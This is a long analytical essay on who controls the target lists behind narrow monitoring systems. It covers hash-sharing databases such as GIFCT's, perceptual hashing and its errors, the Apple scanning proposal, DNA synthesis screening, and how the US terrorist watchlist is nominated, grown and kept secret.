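# Who Controls the Lists Behind Narrow Monitoring, and How Much of Them Can Be Public

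## What a target list is and who controls it

A scoped monitor checks activity for specified targets and should ignore everything else. US airport security compares passengers' details with parts of the government's terrorist watchlist. Large online platforms share hashes of terrorist videos through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, and compare uploads with those hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that lets software recognise a copy of a file without storing the file. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with sequences from dangerous viruses and bacteria. AI companies similarly look for a few kinds of misuse in requests to their models, though they mostly use trained classifiers.

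A narrow monitor's target list is the set of names, hashes, sequences or categories it flags, and each item on the list is an entry. The list-keeper is the body that maintains the list and can add, change or delete entries. A nominator is a body that proposes entries to the list-keeper. Often neither builds or runs the monitor. Whoever can change the list can change what the system monitors without altering the rest of the system, so outsiders have a reason to want to see the list, though list-keepers often have reasons to hide it.

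A narrow monitor limits what it reports, but it still examines every passenger or every upload. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) call client-side scanning, in which software checks files on people's own phones and computers, "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". These fourteen security researchers consider the search itself an intrusion, however short the list. Defenders of narrow monitoring care more about what anybody learns from the search, which depends on the list.

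### The four parts of a target list

The criterion is the rule for what belongs on the list, and the entries are the items on it. The matching rule is the test for whether something the monitor observes counts as an entry, and the response is what happens after a match.

Secure Flight, the US programme for checking airline passengers, shows why the response to a match should be considered separately. As the Department of Homeland Security has described it, travellers give their full name, date of birth and gender when they book, and the Transportation Security Administration compares these with government lists. A match with the No Fly List keeps a person off the plane, while a match with the Selectee List leads to extra screening. Moving a name from one list to the other greatly affects that person but requires no change to the software.

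In *Outside Looking In*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) divide content moderation on online platforms more finely, into definition, detection, evaluation, enforcement, appeal and education. They note that detection, evaluation and enforcement can become a single step when a platform blocks files automatically at upload. Nobody then reviews a file between the match and the block, so the person who adds an entry to the list has in effect already decided to block every copy.

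Each part can have a different owner. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check iCloud photos for child sexual abuse material, but never put it into service. According to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System*, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of such material, would supply the database, and Apple's system would compare photos against it. After a substantial number of matches on one account, Apple's staff would look at the images and decide whether to tell NCMEC, which might then go to the police. Lawmakers set the criterion, because they define which images are illegal.

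The law also keeps the company that runs the scanner from checking the list against the original images, because possessing such images is a crime in many countries. Abelson and colleagues explain that NCMEC and its British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation, have legal protection to keep the originals. Companies receive only the hashes.

Britain has divided the work differently for intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them. Parliament made the sharing an offence. In May 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, decided to recommend that certain services use hash matching to find such images, and its *Statement* (2026) names StopNCII.org as the database to equal or better. Victims act as the nominators by providing the material behind StopNCII's hashes. The platforms choose how close a match must be and what to do when they find one. According to Ofcom's *Draft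 Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026), a platform that sets its matching to catch as much as possible, or that uses unverified hashes, will probably need people to review a larger share of the matches.

Each part can also be public or secret independently of the others. Apple published its matching design but not the entries, and Abelson and colleagues, who opposed the plan, praised the company for publishing the design. Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA, a matching algorithm for abuse images, only under a nondisclosure agreement, whereas Meta released its PDQ algorithm as open source in 2019. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) describes protocols that hide matches from users and can optionally hide the hashes too.

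A public criterion may reveal very little about the entries on a list. The Chinese rules behind blocking on the messaging app WeChat are public, but they prohibit, for example, content that "disrupts social order and stability", and each company has to work out for itself what that covers. Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020) reports that neither the sender nor the recipient of a blocked message gets a notice.

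### How matching works

When the targets are people, a monitor compares identifying details. A false positive is a flag on something that is not a true target, in this case typically a traveller who shares a name with somebody on the list. Extra details such as birth date and gender reduce these mix-ups, because fewer people share all of them. But spellings vary and clerks mistype, so requiring an exact match will miss some real targets, and allowing looser matches will stop more people who are not on the list.

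Matching files requires one of two kinds of hash. An exact, or cryptographic, hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Identical hashes almost certainly come from the same file, so false positives are negligible, but anyone can avoid a match by making a trivial edit.

How reliably a matching hash identifies a file depends on the hash function. WeChat used MD5, an old function with known weaknesses. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exploited those weaknesses to make pairs of images with the same MD5 hash, one politically sensitive and the other harmless. Its researchers sent the sensitive image between accounts registered outside China, where WeChat did not censor. WeChat then began to block the harmless image between accounts registered in China. This deliberate false positive showed that WeChat was watching the foreign accounts and using what it found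 to extend its list.

A perceptual hash stays similar when someone slightly alters an image or video. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) describes a simple version, average hashing. The software shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey pixels and works out their average brightness. It then writes 1 for each pixel that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the rest, and those 64 digits are the hash. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their digits differ. In general, given a list *D* of hashes, a hash function *h*, a distance *d* and a threshold *ε*, the monitor flags a file *s* if some entry *x* in *D* satisfies

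*d*(*h*(*s*), *x*) ≤ *ε*

Suppose adding a small logo to a picture flips three of the 64 digits. The copy still matches at a threshold of six, but not at two. Platforms can set the threshold to suit the use, and a higher one catches more altered copies but also matches more innocent pictures.

All known perceptual hashes produce errors. They capture how a picture looks overall rather than what it shows. In Ofcom's example, similar photos of two different hamburgers may match, while two very different photos of the same hamburger should not. Ofcom also reproduces two unrelated, unedited pictures that have the same hash under NeuralHash, the algorithm Apple developed for its 2021 plan. Even rare false matches can outnumber the correct ones. If a service checks a billion images a day with a rule that makes one error per million images, and a hundred of the images are true targets, it will raise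 about 1,100 flags, of which ten in every eleven will be wrong.

DNA screening relies on similarity search. Software checks each order, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, for stretches that closely match a sequence of concern, which is DNA or RNA that could contribute to harm and that synthesis companies should therefore flag. Exact matching would be a poor test because natural strains vary and many different strings encode the same protein. The rule therefore has to specify how long a stretch must be and how closely it must match. A typical false positive is a gene for routine cell functions that a dangerous bacterium shares with its harmless relatives.

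A flag can also be wrong when the matching worked perfectly, if the entry should never have been on the list. This applies to lists of people, files and DNA. A better algorithm can't fix such an error, so someone has to check the entry against the criterion. Ofcom points out that this can be difficult or impossible with hashes, particularly where possessing the original files would be illegal.

### The same scanner with a new list

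Suppose a scanner on a phone computes a perceptual hash of each photo and compares it with a list that arrives in regular software updates. If a photo matches an entry, the scanner sends the photo and the owner's account name to a reporting office; otherwise, no information about the photo leaves the phone. At first, every entry comes from an image of child abuse. Then the list-keeper adds the hashes of forty leaflets from an opposition party. The new entries are 64 digits long, like the old ones, and the digits don't show what the original picture was. After the next update, the scanner starts reporting people who have photographed one of the leaflets.

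A system for finding images of child abuse will also find people who read the opposition's leaflets if images of those leaflets are added to its list. The code doesn't change, and every privacy protection still works as designed. The encryption holds, and the reporting office learns nothing about photos that match no entry.

Abelson and colleagues write that with client-side scanning, "only policy decisions prevent the scanning expanding" to other material that interests governments. A government could order the company or the list-keeper to add entries, and outsiders could bribe the staff or hack their computers. An attacker could also get past an honest list-keeper by taking a genuine abuse image, altering it until its hash also matches the leaflet's, and arranging for it to reach the list. A list-keeper who looked at every image before adding it would see an abuse image and have no reason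 to reject it.

Human reviewers, which Apple's plan included, could catch this because they would open the matched photo and see a leaflet. They are a check on the entries as long as they see the picture and are free to refuse to pass it on, but a government that can dictate the list may also be able to control the reviewers.

Two Chinese systems come close to the imaginary one. From 2009 the Chinese government required Green Dam, a scanning program, on all PCs sold in the country. Abelson and colleagues recount that its promoters advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. WeChat keeps an index of hashes for politically sensitive files. These systems are evidence that the same machinery easily handles political material, but neither is a documented case of somebody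 widening a narrow list.

Widening a list is not always sinister. The British measure on intimate images extends a technique already used against child abuse images, and Ofcom consulted the public in June 2025, almost a year before its decision. The leaflets were added to their list without such notice, and the phones' owners had no way to find out.

### What the promise of narrow monitoring depends on

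The hope behind much narrow monitoring is what Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call structured transparency, which means allowing a desired use of information without also allowing misuse. A system achieves this to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who should be able to know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. They argue that cryptography can do the same for far more complicated questions, so that a hospital could let a researcher compute one statistic from patient records without handing over a copy.

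A handler could retrain the dog to detect banknotes. The dog would still open no bags, and the handler would still learn only one fact about each bag, but that fact would now be whether it smelled of banknotes.

Trask and colleagues account for this problem in their framework, which has five components. Input privacy keeps data hidden from those who process it, and output privacy stops the recipient of a result from working back to the data. Input verification shows that the data came from a trusted source, and output verification shows that the processing had the properties it should have. Flow governance concerns who has the authority to modify the arrangement. The leaflet scanner can score well on both kinds of privacy. It can also pass both kinds of verification, because the list did come from the list-keeper and the phone did run the comparison it was supposed to run. It fails on flow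 governance because one body could change the list alone. Trask and colleagues suggest spreading control among several parties, like a safe-deposit box that needs more than one key. They also concede that precise enforcement "by no means guarantees" that the information flow is good.

The promise to reveal only what a specific purpose needs therefore holds only while the list stays narrow. Kulshrestha and Mayer came to distrust their own design for this reason. They wrote in an op-ed, reported in Engadget's *Researchers say they built a CSAM detection system like Apple's*, that their system "could be easily repurposed for surveillance and censorship". Some monitors are harder to repurpose. Abelson and colleagues mention speed cameras that detect only speeding at one location, and copiers whose software refuses to copy banknotes. Giving a speed camera a new target means rebuilding it, whereas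 a hash scanner needs only an update.

Secrecy makes the danger worse because, as Abelson and colleagues write, it is unclear how anyone would detect an illegitimate entry when the target material has to stay hidden. The obvious remedy is to publish as much of the list as possible, but there are two standing objections.

### Two objections to publication

The evasion objection is that people who know what a monitor flags can change their behavior until it no longer flags them. Kamara and colleagues describe a user who extracts the hashes from a phone, tests images against them and alters any that match.

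One objection to publishing these lists is that some would harm people if read. A catalogue of hazardous DNA sequences, for example, tells a would-be attacker which ones to look for. Hashes can also reveal the content they were made from. Abelson and colleagues cite Neal Krawetz, who showed that PhotoDNA hashes can be decoded into grey thumbnails, 26 pixels square, in which a viewer can sometimes identify the person.

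## How names enter the US terrorist watchlist, and why it grew

The US government has made public the central rule for its terrorist watchlist, but it keeps secret the names and much of the guidance officials use to apply the rule. The list went into service on December 1, 2003, in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before then, agencies kept separate lists, some in card catalogues. The list is now officially called the Terrorist Screening Dataset. The Threat Screening Center, known until March 2025 as the Terrorist Screening Center, maintains it. The FBI runs the center with staff on loan from other departments.

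### From a tip to the airport

Suppose the police in another country tell a US embassy that a local man has sent money to a bomb-maker. The CIA believes the tip and nominates the man for the watchlist. International cases like this one go to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), according to *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The center keeps a classified database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). The man's TIDE record holds his identifying details and the "derogatory information", the government's term for the reasons to suspect him.

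In purely domestic cases, names reach the Screening Center from the FBI's own files, because only the FBI can investigate these cases and nominate people in them for the watchlist.

The Screening Center makes the final decision on both routes. The nominating agency reviews the case first, then NCTC or the FBI, and then the Center, and reviewers at each stage should reject a nomination that falls short of the standard. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) describes the same order. Reviewers check the nomination against the standard rather than investigating the man afresh, so a false tip that sounds credible could pass every stage. Clerical errors can pass too. CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023) recounts how an FBI agent once put a Stanford doctoral student on the list by checking the wrong box.

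Once the Center adds the man to the watchlist, it shares his name and date of birth, with any photographs, fingerprints or iris scans, but the reasons for listing him stay in the classified database. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) receives the parts of the list that concern flying, so he may be unable to print a boarding pass. Consular officers check the list when he applies for a visa. Police officers who stop his car can find his listing through the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database. Agencies also check the watchlist when people apply for passports or security clearances, or try to buy firearms or explosives.

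Foreign governments that have sharing agreements with the United States also receive watchlist entries. Because foreign governments supply tips too, one country's suspicion of a person can lead border guards in another country to stop that person.

Most people who act on an entry cannot judge whether it belongs on the list. An officer at a traffic stop sees an instruction to call the Screening Center, which confirms the match or rules it out. The FBI tells officers to approach with caution and not to mention the watchlist to the driver.

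GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) reports that 12 of 26 law enforcement agencies interviewed in four states said their officers did not consistently report encounters with people who might be on the list. The sample was not representative, but each unreported encounter is a missed chance to correct a record.

### The tests for each part of the list

The general test is reasonable suspicion. According to GAO, the nominator must rely on "articulable intelligence or information" that, taken as a whole, creates a reasonable suspicion that the person is engaged, has been engaged or intends to engage in terrorism, or in preparing, aiding or furthering it. "Articulable" means that the nominator must be able to state the grounds, so a hunch should not qualify. But the grounds can be weak, and the American Civil Liberties Union objects in *March 2013 Watchlist Guidance* that uncorroborated or even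 questionably reliable information can be enough.

Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard than probable cause, which police need for an arrest. David Gomez, a former senior FBI agent, told The Intercept that probable cause would justify building as big a file as possible on somebody, but mere suspicion would not. The test also does not require membership of any organisation. Classified figures that The Intercept published in 2014 showed that 280,000 of the 680,000 people on the list, more than 40%, had no recognised affiliation with a terrorist group. Critics took this as proof that the standard is loose, and it may be, although people who plan attacks alone also have no affiliation.

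A nomination must also include enough personal details for an analyst to tell whether a traveller is the person on the list or only has a similar name. Such mix-ups were once common. In late 2006, a TSA official said the government had mistakenly matched about 30,000 airline passengers with its watchlists over the preceding year.

Stricter tests apply to some parts of the list. This is how GAO describes them for US citizens and permanent residents:

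| Part of the watchlist | Test | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a specified kind of threat | No flights to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion, plus criteria that the government keeps secret | Extra airport screening, perhaps an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | Reasonable suspicion | May be the same as for the Selectee List |
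| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or entry |
| Watchlist exceptions | Less than reasonable suspicion, but a connection with a known or suspected terrorist | No expedited airport screening; closer immigration checks for permanent residents |

To be put on the No Fly List, a person must also either pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the US homeland or a US government facility abroad and its staff, or pose a threat of carrying out any violent act of terrorism and be capable of it. The man who sent money to a bomb-maker would probably meet the general test for the watchlist, since he aided terrorism. He could still fly, because sending money alone doesn't make him a threat to an aircraft or show that he could carry out an attack himself.

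The secret criteria for the Selectee List may make little difference at the airport, because people who don't meet them can still go on the Expanded Selectee List and may face the same screening. The two lists differ in other ways that GAO left out of its public report as sensitive. The rules on which identifying details each part of the watchlist requires are also secret.

Under the exceptions, the government can list people without any suspicion about their own conduct. The ACLU points out that a person's association with somebody on the list may be wholly innocent, as a brother's or flatmate's could be. Officials limit the harm by sending this part of the list mainly to the Departments of Homeland Security and State for visa and immigration checks, though agencies can approve further uses among themselves. An exception for associates also tends to make a list grow, because every suspect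 the Center adds has relatives and friends who may then qualify.

### Who can change the criterion

These tests come from the WatchlistingGuidance, which an informal interagency council drafts and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, approves. Congress did not write the tests, and no statute gives the drafting council its authority. The government does not publish the guidance, and the public could read the 2013 version only because The Intercept obtained a copy.

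Officials can therefore widen or narrow the criterion without a vote in Congress or notice to the people it affects, and they have done both. The Obama administration loosened the criteria for the No Fly List in 2010. In 2023 the FBI told CBS News that it had tightened the identification test, and that people already on the list would come off if their files contained too little information to meet the new standard.

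### How large the lists have been

In 2006, CBS News obtained a copy of the No Fly List that had 44,000 names, including Evo Morales, then president of Bolivia. After a public backlash, the government cut the list to about 4,000 names by late 2009. By August 2013 it had grown to 47,000, according to the documents in The Intercept.

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a Detroit-bound airliner with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. Abdulmutallab had a record in TIDE but was not on the watchlist. President Obama told agencies to take corrective action, and GAO later reviewed how their changes had affected nominations and the make-up of the list. The looser No Fly criteria followed in 2010.

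For the watchlist as a whole, the reported figures rise until 2023 and then fall:

| Date | Reported size | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | about 120,000 | people | CBS News |
| August 2013 | 680,000 | people | The Intercept |
| 2017 | 1.16 million | individuals | CBS News |
| End of 2023 | about 2 million | names of people | CBS News |
| August 2024 | 1.1 million | persons | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |

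The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a federal body that oversees counterterrorism programmes. According to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, the board published its figure in a January 2025 report, which also put the number of Americans on the list at about 6,000.

The list almost certainly grew until 2017, but the last two figures are hard to reconcile. If both are right and both count people, the list lost about 900,000 people in eight months. The FBI's 2023 plan to remove thin files would have shrunk the list, but CBS News gave no number of removals, and the plan alone isn't evidence of what happened in 2024.

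The figures may also count different things. One person can have several aliases, so a count of names can exceed a count of people. A total may also include or omit the exceptions, whom the government does not regard as suspected terrorists. A similar mix-up occurred in 2014, when the Associated Press reported from court filings that the government had added 1.5 million names in five years. A counterterrorism official told The Intercept that the statistic also counted new information about people already on the list. PCLOB's 2024 figure is the safer one for the number of people because PCLOB had official access, whereas CBS News based its 2 million on court records, government documents and interviews.

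### Additions and rejections

PCLOB also published a table of nominations, which shows that from 2016 to 2022 the Screening Center accepted about 1.03 million additions and rejected about 44,100, or one for every 23 it accepted. The table's totals for all nominations are higher because they include requests to change or delete existing entries, so they can't be used to calculate a rejection rate for new names.

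A rejection rate of about 4% could mean that the Center's final review is lax, or that the nominating agencies and NCTC had already removed most of the weak nominations. To find out which, an auditor would have to reread a sample of accepted nominations and judge how many met the standard.

The additions nearly equal the size of the list in August 2024, so either the Center removed a large number of people over the same period, or many of the people added were not new to the list.

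### What a nominator stands to lose

A simple model helps to explain why agencies propose so many names. The costs in it are invented for illustration. Suppose a nominator thinks that a person is a threat with probability *p*. Listing somebody harmless costs the nominator *c*, and failing to list a real threat costs *H*. The expected cost of listing the person is (1 − *p*)*c*, and the expected cost of leaving them off is *pH*. Listing is the cheaper choice whenever

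*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*)

Let *H* be 1,000. If *c* is 1, the nominator lists anyone whose chance of being a threat exceeds 0.1%. If *c* is 50, the threshold rises to 4.8%, or about one in 21. The threshold rises because the penalty for a mistake is larger, while the danger and what the nominator knows about the person stay the same.

For the agencies, *c* is probably low. The person on the list bears most of the harm from a wrong entry and usually never learns of it, so the official who made the mistake rarely faces consequences. But missing an attacker can lead to hearings and dismissals. Agencies may even get credit for listing more people. When TIDE reached a million people in 2013, the NCTC called the total "a milestone" in an internal document and a testament to its staff's hard work.

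The reasonable suspicion standard should keep people off the list if the chance that they are terrorists is only one in a thousand. But the Screening Center reviewers who enforce it also have more to fear from rejecting a future attacker than from accepting a harmless person. Three rounds of review catch fewer unjustified nominations if all the reviewers share this bias.

The history of the No Fly List fits the model. The 2006 backlash, with a head of state on the list, gave officials more reason to avoid wrong entries, and they then cut the list by about nine-tenths. The bombing attempt gave them more reason to avoid missing someone, and the list grew more than tenfold. Other explanations are possible, and a model this simple can fit many histories. The model does suggest that secrecy makes a list longer, because the embarrassment that led officials to cut the No Fly List began with a leaked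 copy.

### Why old names stay

A list can also grow without any change in what nominators do, if names go on faster than they come off. In a second illustration, the Center adds *a* people a year and removes a fraction *r* of those on the list. The list stops growing when removals equal additions, which happens at a size of

*a* / *r*

The 1.03 million additions from 2016 to 2022 average about 147,000 a year. At that pace, the list would level off at about 2.9 million people if the Center removed 5% of the list each year, and at about 0.98 million if it removed 15%. Tripling the removal rate has the same effect on the final size as cutting additions by two-thirds.

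The list approaches its final size slowly. With 5% annual removal, it takes more than thirteen years to close half the gap between its current and final size, and with 15% a little over four. A government that wants a shorter list soon therefore needs a one-off purge as well as better routine review.

The model also gives a rough test of the published sizes. If the list started at 1.16 million people in 2017 and gained 147,000 a year, it would reach 2 million in 2023 only if almost nobody was removed. To stay near 1.1 million, the Center would have to remove about 13% of the list each year. These removal rates imply very different levels of record maintenance, which is another reason to doubt that the 2023 and 2024 figures count the same thing.

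Older evidence suggests a low removal rate in TIDE, the database that feeds the watchlist. The Intercept reported that NCTC had created more than 430,000 records since 2010 and deleted only 50,000 on the grounds that a link to terrorism had been refuted or that the person did not meet the criteria. The deletions amount to roughly 2% of TIDE a year. TIDE is larger than the watchlist and has a lower bar for entry, so the watchlist's removal rate may differ.

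Officials admitted to CBS News that some names should probably come off and that they lack the staff to audit every file regularly. Russ Travers, who helped create the watchlist, said he was sure that many people in the database were dead.

According to GAO, an entry can become wrong because the information behind it later proves false, because an innocent traveller's details end up in a suspect's record, or because the person has since cut ties with terrorists. Somebody has to notice the problem before it can be corrected. The FBI is supposed to request a removal when it closes an investigation after finding no link to terrorism, which gives domestic cases a point for review, but a tip about someone abroad may have no such point. Appeals remove few names. GAO counted 88 citizens and permanent residents removed this way in almost two years.

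### The case for a long list

Defenders of a broad watchlist can accept the first model but still conclude that a low threshold is right, if a missed attack is a thousand times worse than a wrong entry for everybody and not only for the agency. They regard the list as an early warning system. Travers told CBS News that an entry means only that some agency has a reason for wanting a closer look, not that the person is a terrorist. For many people on the list, the consequence is an extra search or a few more questions. Only the No Fly List keeps people off a plane.

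Abdulmutallab is the best example for supporters of a broad watchlist. His father had warned the government about him, and it had a record of his name, but he was not on the list used to screen passengers. Intelligence about a plot usually arrives in fragments, so a standard that demands strong evidence will exclude some people because nobody has yet put together the fragments about them. If they are on a broad list, a border officer or a consular official can add the next fragment.

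This argument depends on wrong entries doing little harm, which isn't true for some people. In lawsuits, people have described being handcuffed at gunpoint by police, failing background checks for jobs, and being interrogated by foreign intelligence services, all of which they attribute to the watchlist. The harm also depends on who receives the name, because a US agency that means only to ask for a closer look can't control what a foreign police force does with it.

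A longer list can also weaken the warning, because officers have less reason to take any one match seriously when most matches concern people who are very unlikely to be dangerous. As Gomez put it, "If everything is terrorism, then nothing is terrorism." The 2013 figures give this worry some support. The Obama administration had repeatedly called al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, the group behind the Detroit attempt, the most significant external threat to the United States. That group accounted for 8,211 people on the list, the fewest of the ten largest groups, while the Taliban accounted for 62,794. A small group can be more dangerous than a large one, so the figures don't prove that the priorities were bad. But an officer who knew only that someone was on the list would have known little about how dangerous that person was.

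One failed bombing shows that the threshold was too high in one man's case, but not how far to lower it. To judge that, the government would need to know how many of the people it added under looser criteria turned out to be dangerous. The Intercept article doesn't report that number, though the documents it covers include detailed totals for fingerprints, iris scans and facial images.

### When the meaning of terrorism widens

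So far the watchlist has grown mostly because more people have been added under much the same definition of terrorism. Since 2025 the Trump administration has widened who the definition covers by designating Latin American criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations, including the Sinaloa Cartel, the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and MS-13. *Trump's Terrorist Designations*, a tracker from the Americas Society/Council of the Americas (AS/COA), lists some 20 groups. An Ecuadorian group brought the total to 21 in September 2026 (PBS News, *Trump list of U.S.-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*, 2026), and the total was 22 by mid-November (KRGV, *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*, 2026).

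The reasonable suspicion test covers conduct in aid of terrorism. Once the government treats a cartel as a terrorist organisation, work for the cartel can count as such conduct without any change to the test. A smuggler who would earlier have been a criminal suspect could then be added to the terrorist watchlist. The government already had a separate list for organised crime, the Transnational Organized Crime Actor Detection Program, which held about 40,000 people in 2023, so some of the new terrorism suspects may have moved from that list to the watchlist.

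The effect at the border has been large. *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* (Giaritelli, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner in July 2026, reported that Customs and Border Protection was on course for 12,292 encounters with known or suspected terrorists at the Canadian and Mexican borders that year. That would be 16 times as many as before, which implies an earlier level of about 770. The Examiner attributes the rise to the cartel designations. The figure is a projection of matches, and the same person can be matched at the border twice, so it doesn't show how many people the Center added. Readers who miss the change of definition could easily mistake the increase for a sixteenfold rise in the danger from people planning attacks.

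The designations are public, so outsiders could follow this widening group by group, but they don't know how many people are on the watchlist because of it or how close a connection to a cartel the Center requires.

### Americans on the list

The watchlist has always been able to include Americans. About 5,000 were on it in August 2013, and PCLOB later counted about 6,000, a much smaller rise than for the list as a whole. Some are listed for links to international terrorism. GAO's public report omits the number and composition of citizens and permanent residents on the list because agencies considered that information sensitive, so readers cannot tell how many are purely domestic cases.

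In early 2026 a dispute began over whether the Department of Homeland Security was keeping a list of its own. A protester in Maine recorded a federal agent saying, "We have a nice little database and now you're considered a domestic terrorist." The department denied running a database of domestic terrorists. Todd Lyons, acting director of the department's Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency (ICE), told Congress that no database was tracking US citizens.

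In *ICE Expands Watchlist Effort*, Klippenstein (2026) then published a job notice from Xcelerate Solutions, a government contractor. The company wanted an analyst with a Top Secret clearance to join a "watchlisting team" that supports ICE. The duties included nominating people for a watchlist and reviewing earlier nominations.

The notice shows that a contractor was hiring for watchlist work on behalf of ICE, but not that the work concerned protesters. The job title was "Criminal Analyst", and Klippenstein acknowledges that the job may concern only transnational criminals and people in the country illegally. Only the FBI can nominate people to the terrorist watchlist for purely domestic terrorism, so ICE analysts who follow the rules could nominate people only on other grounds.

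Klippenstein also reports that the department maintains several secret lists with information about domestic targets, under code names such as Sparta and Reaper. His sources are unnamed, and he describes one as a senior official who confirmed that the systems exist but denied that they are technically watchlists. The claim may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

The official denials do not rule out such systems. In government usage, "watchlist" often means only the Terrorist Screening Dataset, so an agency can hold files on people and truthfully say that it has no watchlist. The department's statement is also consistent with domestic entries on the main watchlist, because the FBI, part of the Department of Justice, runs that list. Lyons's assurance is harder to defend if he meant the whole government, because PCLOB counted thousands of Americans on the watchlist, but it could be accurate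 if he meant only ICE.

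## Shared hash databases: who adds an entry

Online platforms share a hash list for terrorist images and videos, and any company with access can add an entry by itself. No one can refuse an entry the way the Threat Screening Center can refuse a nomination to the terrorist watchlist. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, maintains the list and calls it the hash-sharing database.

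### From one platform's find to another's match

Suppose a moderator at a video platform finds an Islamic State recruitment film. The company's software computes a hash of the film. The company then checks that the film meets GIFCT's criterion, called its taxonomy, and labels the hash with details such as the group that made the film and the kind of content. It uploads the hash and labels, but not the film or any details about the user who posted it.

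Weeks later, somebody posts a copy on a second platform. As GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* describes the process, that platform automatically hashes the upload, finds the matching entry and sends the post to a human reviewer, who applies the platform's own rules. The reviewer might delete the copy, or leave it up because it is part of a news report. Adding an entry does not by itself remove anything on other platforms, but each company decides how to use the database, and GIFCT has published no rule against deleting matches without review.

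Only GIFCT and member companies that have signed an information-sharing agreement can see the entries. At the end of 2025, GIFCT had 39 members and named 23 services that were using the database or connecting to it. GIFCT's staff can also create entries. Governments have no access, and GIFCT (2022) reported that none had formally asked for data or access in the preceding year.

Members can comment on each other's entries, and the comments are visible to all members, but a complaint doesn't suspend an entry. According to the *Human Rights Assessment* (2021) by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), only the company that added a hash could remove it. GIFCT commissioned and paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. GIFCT's 2025 report still describes removal as something members choose to do. X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT that year, so if its entries are still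 in the database, it is unclear who can correct them.

GIFCT's Operating Board sets strategy and has a say in admitting new members, but it does not vote on individual entries. According to GIFCT's *Governance* page, the board consists of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, plus up to two companies that the members elect each year, which for 2026 are Discord and Twitch. An advisory committee, mostly from civil society with a minority from governments and international bodies, can make recommendations to the board.

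The board also hears appeals from companies that GIFCT has disciplined for misusing the database, and its decision is final. GIFCT (2022) lists the penalties in its code of conduct, from a private notice to expulsion, but omits the standards of use, citing "operational security", so outsiders don't know what counts as misuse.

A user whose post disappears has to appeal to the platform, not the board. In *HRIA Response Letter*, Rasmussen (2021), then GIFCT's director, stated that companies using the database must have an adequate appeals process. A successful appeal can restore the post on that platform, but the entry stays in the database until the company that added it removes it.

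### How the criterion widened

At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on a UN Security Council sanctions list of al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and their associates. That list is public, so anyone could check whether a group was on it.

In March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live. His video was not connected to any group on the UN list, so the companies created a separate label for it. Since then, members have been able to add footage that attackers make of their own violence, once GIFCT has formally declared an incident. According to GIFCT (2021), its Operating Board made these declarations, which at the time were the only way for content unconnected with the UN list to enter the database, apart from the Christchurch material. By 2022 the highest level of incident required a video by the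 attacker or an accomplice that showed murder or attempted murder and was on a member's platform or certain to reach one. This requirement protected many bystanders' recordings, which did not qualify.

In a report on the taxonomy, GIFCT (2021) called attackers' manifestos "but one example" of what the database had to address. It has since extended the criterion to manifestos, publications with a violent group's branding, and web addresses that host such material.

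GIFCT describes the overall change as a move from a list of groups to a framework based on behaviour. BSR had recommended this move and found near-consensus for it among the experts and others it consulted. Lists of groups had focused attention on Muslims, and they fit far-right violence badly because many far-right attackers belong to no group. In 2022, 97% of the entries with an ideology label were labelled "Islamist extremism", though only one entry in 2,000 had an ideology label.

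The wider criterion is fairer but harder to check. Two people can consult the UN list and agree on whether a group is on it, but they may disagree about whether a poster celebrates an attack. The role of the behavioural labels also seems to have changed. In 2022 GIFCT presented them mainly as a way to sort material that already qualified, but by the end of 2024 it was counting them among the "pathways" for adding hashes. Taken literally, that would let in content that praises an attack even if its maker is not on the UN list and GIFCT has declared no incident. GIFCT still limits the database to severe material from terrorists and violent extremists, but it no longer ties that description to a single official list.

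### What the database contains

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts). An item is a cluster of files that look identical or nearly identical to a person. The average item has about six hashes, and each altered copy may need its own entry.

In June 2022, attackers in Udaipur, India, released a video of themselves killing a man. Members shared 54 distinct items while the incident was active, but by the end of 2025 the Udaipur label was on 119,764 hashes, about a twentieth of the database. By comparison, an attack at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, had three hashes.

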